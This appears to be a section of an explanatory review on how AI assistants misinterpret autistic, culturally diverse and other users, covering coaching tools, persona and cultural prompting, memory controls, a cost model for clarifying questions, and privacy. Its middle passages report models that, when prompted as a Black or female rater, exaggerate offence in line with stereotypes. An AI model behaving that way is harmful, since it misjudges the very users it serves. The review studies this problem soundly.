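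### Coaching non-autistic people

In *NeuroBridge*, a non-autistic user chats with an AI character who is direct and literal. The user picks a topic and types a message, and the software offers three rewordings. If the user asks for ways to speed up a program, for example, one rewording might be a plain question about methods, and the other two might be questions that someone could answer with "yes". If the user picks an ambiguous version, the character asks what they meant, and a panel explains both readings. Other exercises cover figures of speech, emojis and replies that might seem blunt. The developers never mentioned autism in their instructions to the language model because they wanted to avoid its stereotypes of autistic people.

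Three autistic students at Tufts University tried the system at three stages of development and suggested changes. For example, they wanted the character to respond to an unclear message with "Do you mean X or Y?" instead of guessing, because that was closer to what they do themselves.

Twelve non-autistic people aged 18 to 34 then took part in 90-minute sessions. On a scale from 1 to 7, they tended to agree that the system helped them recognize differences in communication style (average 5.83) and that it would influence how they talk to autistic people (5.58). This is weak evidence, because they rated themselves only once, right after the session, and there was no comparison group. All of them agreed that autism is a social difference that "needs understanding by others", but nobody had asked them before the session, and three already knew a lot about autistic communication.

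Some participants may have learned the wrong lesson. One thought the character's comprehension was "a bit below average", and others doubted that anyone would misunderstand such simple emojis. But the autistic advisers had seen similar examples and said these can be confusing in context. Most participants thought the portrayal of autism was accurate, so any mistake in the character could teach people to misread real autistic people.

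Tang, Mo and colleagues (2026) built *NeuroWise*, a coach for a more emotional situation. Alex, a simulated autistic partner, expects pizza every Friday, but the user comes home with strong-smelling Thai food. A bar shows Alex's estimated stress from 0 to 100%. When a message sharply raises that stress, the software explains what Alex may be experiencing and suggests how to respond. In the experiment, 15 non-autistic adults had this help and another 15 talked to Alex without it.

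Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that most communication problems would go away if autistic people changed to fit social norms, and that people with good intentions don't really need to change how they communicate. Average agreement fell by 0.63 points with coaching and rose by 0.30 without it (p = 0.02 for the difference). Tang and colleagues conclude that coaching stops people from blaming autistic people after a difficult conversation. That may be right, but with only 15 people in the uncoached group, the rise of 0.30 could easily be chance.

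Coached users also finished in a median of 8 turns instead of 11, which is 27% fewer, although the paper's summary gives 37%. Alex's final stress did not differ significantly between the groups, so coaching seems to have shortened the conversation without leaving Alex calmer. The stress score comes from a language model and fixed rules that reward users for acknowledging Alex's feelings and offering options. The coach recommends the same things, so users may partly have learned to satisfy the rules. The score agreed well with ratings from two people. Autistic people apparently had no part in the design, and Tang and colleagues list involving them as future work.

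Neither team tested its system with real autistic partners. Researchers could randomly assign non-autistic people to coaching or no coaching, then have each talk to an autistic stranger who doesn't know whether they were coached. The stranger's rating would be the most important result, because non-autistic people's own sense of improvement is unreliable. In the Edinburgh experiments, they often seemed not to notice that a conversation was harder for their autistic partner.

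### Giving the assistant more context

The easiest way to change how an assistant interprets someone is to add a sentence to the prompt. Doing so made GPT-4o much less likely to fault literal speakers, especially when the sentence also said how to treat different neurotypes. But the user has to know that the assistant needs this context and be willing to reveal it.

The way a user reveals their identity also matters. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of signalling identity, such as a name or an explicit statement, in seven models. The models' responses were broadly similar across signals but varied enough to change conclusions about which groups a model treats differently. A prompt that helps in one wording may therefore not help in another.

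Naming a group in the prompt can even move a model's answers further from that group's views. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 models rate how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were, then compared the ratings with those of real people. When the prompt named no group, the models' ratings were closest to those of white, college-educated people. When models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, were told to answer as a Black, Asian or female rater, their ratings moved slightly further from that group's on average.

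The harm was mostly in judgements of offensiveness. Black raters scored comments 0.052 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, but telling these models to answer as a Black person raised their scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised their scores by 0.039. The models seem to have applied a stereotype that these groups take offence easily. The largest loss for a single group was for Black raters, and it was equivalent to moving about 30% of a model's ratings one step further from theirs on a five-point scale. Imitating a group's ratings is a different task from understanding a message written by one of its members, but a model that exaggerates how a group reacts could well make similar mistakes about a user.

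### Cultural prompting

Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer like someone from a particular country. The best-known test is in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), by Tao, Viberg and colleagues, who later added newer models. They gave each model ten survey questions about values, placed its answers on a map of the world's cultures, and measured how far they were from each of 107 countries and territories. They then repeated the questions, telling the model it was a person born and living in the country being compared.

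For GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought the answers closer to 71% of the countries and territories. The distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the distance to Finland, which GPT-4o's ordinary answers had matched almost perfectly, rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The model may have exaggerated what makes Finns different, or it may have less information about Finland than its ordinary answers suggested.

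Newer models have the same problem. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested eight models on six countries, using a different survey. Cultural prompting reduced the total distance by 16.7% for GPT-5 and about 13% for Claude Opus 4, but increased it by 27% for Llama 3.1. When told to answer as French people, all eight models answered more like Americans than like the French.

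The language of the prompt also matters. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), cultural prompts for the United States and China reduced the total distance by 18.7% in English but only 4.9% in Chinese. Users who write in their own language may therefore gain less, although GPT-4.1's answers were already fairly close to China's when the questions were in Chinese. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), Eren and Cook found that prompts written by an automatic search often worked better than handwritten ones. But the search aimed directly at reducing the distance, so some of the improvement may be specific to the survey.

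These surveys measure values rather than mentalizing. In a bachelor's thesis, *Cultural prompting and Theory of Mind in LLMs*, Van Sprang (2025) tested mentalizing directly by asking four older models theory of mind questions in French, German, Russian or Thai, with and without a description of the matching culture. The description made no significant difference (p = 0.767).

This doesn't show that cultural prompting is useless for mentalizing, because the correct answers were the same in every language, as in other translated tests. A model would gain nothing by learning from the prompt that people in Thailand and France interpret a story differently.

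### Letting users decide what counts

People can't easily judge whether personal information improves an assistant's answers if they don't know when the assistant is using it. The autistic people Wohn and colleagues interviewed were divided about the changed advice. The researchers argue that users should be able to see how disclosing something about themselves affects an answer, and control when the assistant uses that information.

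Taheri and colleagues asked their 12 disabled participants about controlling an assistant's memory by having it ask whether to remember each message, keep separate memories for different purposes, or forget information after a time. Five participants instead wanted to see what the assistant had stored or where the information in an answer came from, and one of them called being able to view and delete memories "a safety net". Another wanted the assistant to say when a stored fact was shaping its answer, and why. But one participant cared only about who could get into their ChatGPT account.

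These are preferences, and the interviews didn't test whether any of the controls reduces misreading. Each control also takes effort to use, especially one that requires a decision about every message. A notice that the assistant had used a stored fact wouldn't show how the fact changed the answer. The assistant could instead give the answers with and without the fact when they differ in substance. This would add reading only when the fact mattered.

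### Asking the right people to judge

Developers could also have members of a group judge the training examples and test answers about that group. This might help, since the advisers to *NeuroBridge* recognized that an emoji could be confusing when non-autistic participants thought its meaning was obvious. Occhipinti and colleagues also warn that naming a group in a prompt is no substitute for recruiting people from it.

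Their results also suggest that instruction training is a source of the problem. Before it, models tended to move closer to every group named in the prompt, but afterwards the same models moved closer to some groups and away from others. This doesn't show that different raters would fix the problem. Nobody appears to have trained an assistant on autistic people's judgements and then measured whether it understands autistic users better.

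This remedy requires nothing from the user, but it needs many judgements from members of the group. The data that Occhipinti and colleagues used contain 43,402 judgements from 971 people, but only about six per text. They combined at most two characteristics, such as race and gender, because narrower groups had too few raters. A developer who wanted reliable judgements from, say, autistic people who speak Nigerian English would have to recruit and pay them.

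### When asking beats guessing

An assistant that is unsure which of two things a user means can guess or ask. Suppose, with invented costs, that a wrong reading costs the user 5 and a question costs 1, and that the answer settles the matter. Let p be the probability of one reading and 1 − p the probability of the other. An assistant that guesses will pick the likelier reading, so its chance of being wrong is the smaller of the two numbers, written min(p, 1 − p). It should ask when the expected cost of guessing is higher than the cost of the question:

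5 × min(p, 1 − p) > 1

This is true whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.8. In the invented population of blunt and polite writers, a reader with the majority's expectations puts the probability that a blunt message is hostile at 0.53. Guessing then has an expected loss of 5 × 0.47 = 2.35, so the reader should ask. Asking helps a direct speaker even more, because the guess "hostile" is wrong for 88% of their blunt messages, which gives them an average loss of 4.4.

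At p = 0.95, the expected loss from guessing is only 0.25, so the assistant doesn't ask. If it is overconfident, and the likelier reading is right only half the time for this kind of user, the expected loss is really 2.5. The assistant still calculates 0.25 and guesses, so being able to ask questions helps only if it recognizes that it may be wrong.

The consequences of a wrong reading matter as much as its probability. If a wrong reading were 50 times as bad as asking, perhaps because the assistant was about to send an email to the wrong person, it should ask even at p = 0.95. If the user could fix a mistake so easily that a wrong reading was less than twice as bad as asking, it should never ask, because the chance of a wrong guess between two readings is at most 0.5. Under a similar rule published by OpenAI and quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong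 assumption against the burden of asking, and usually attempt an answer first.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to ask a clarifying question when a request is open-ended. The system lists several things the user might want, predicts how each kind of user would answer a question, and estimates how much the answer would improve its response. It asks only if the improvement is worth the trouble of asking. In simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

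When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, the system asked fewer questions, as the rule predicts. But language models played all the users. A simulated user always notices a mistake and explains it clearly, while a real one may give up or assume the assistant was right.

Ordinary models have often failed to ask for clarification even when they could recognize that a question was ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models factual questions, many of them ambiguous, such as who played Annie, a role that appears in several films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the question, no model asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time. The models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so the first figure overstates how well they detect ambiguity.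 Longer reasoning may not solve this, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification at its higher reasoning settings.

### What questions cost the user

Even a good question from an assistant can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within one week.

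People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reading the answers they received (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and accepted more of the flawed ones unchanged (52%, compared with 39%). This is partly reasonable, because the answers fitted their preferences better, and they accepted more of the correct ones too. But they were especially likely to accept a mistake on a subject the assistant had asked about (60%, compared with 43% for other mistakes). Being asked about one part of a decision seems to have made people trust what the assistant said about it, even when the mistake had nothing to do with what they had told it.

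Some people would also have to answer more questions than others. In the invented population, an assistant that asked about every blunt message would question harmless direct speakers eight times as often as harmless majority writers. That is better than treating them as hostile, but someone who has to explain their tone every day might reasonably find it insulting. Choosing between two concrete meanings, as the autistic advisers suggested, is probably less work than answering an open request to clarify.

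Questions are also much less useful for judging whether someone is dangerous, because a person who means harm can lie.

### Stereotypes, surveillance and a person's own corrections

Modelling users' groups more closely can replace one misreading with another, which is the strongest reason to be wary of it. An assistant that expects autistic people to be literal will misjudge those who enjoy sarcasm. It also has to learn who is autistic, by asking or by inferring it from how people write. A company that keeps a record of this could lose it to hackers, use it for advertising or have to hand it to a court, and users may not know that the record exists.

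An assistant can avoid part of this problem by learning from a person's own corrections. Occhipinti and colleagues cite research in which raters' past judgements predicted their next ones better than demographic labels did. Payne and colleagues found a similar pattern when people predicted others' opinions.

The blunt-message model shows how quickly corrections could work. Suppose an assistant knows how common direct speakers are but not whether this user is one. It asks about a blunt message and learns that the user meant no harm. The table shows what it should do when the user sends another blunt message, with the same penalties as before.

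| Harmless blunt messages so far | Probability that the next one is hostile | Expected cost of guessing | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.9 | No |

After two questions the assistant can stop asking, and the user never has to name a group. The assistant could still be wrong on a day when the user really is angry, but it would be wrong less often than one that started from scratch each time.

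Corrections don't remove the privacy problem, because a record of someone's habits can be as revealing as a label. A long list of notes that a user meant something literally might let a company guess that the user is autistic. Storing the notes on the user's device would help, and one participant interviewed by Taheri and colleagues wanted information to stay on the device for this reason. Letting the notes expire would also limit the risk, but the user would have to correct the same mistakes again.

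Learning from corrections also depends on the user noticing a mistake and having a chance to object. When someone pastes a colleague's message into ChatGPT, the colleague can't object to how it is read, and a user may never learn that a safety filter has flagged them. Developers can find these mistakes only by testing with people from the groups concerned. Volunteers could disclose their neurotype or first language for a test, so the company wouldn't need to record that information for every user.
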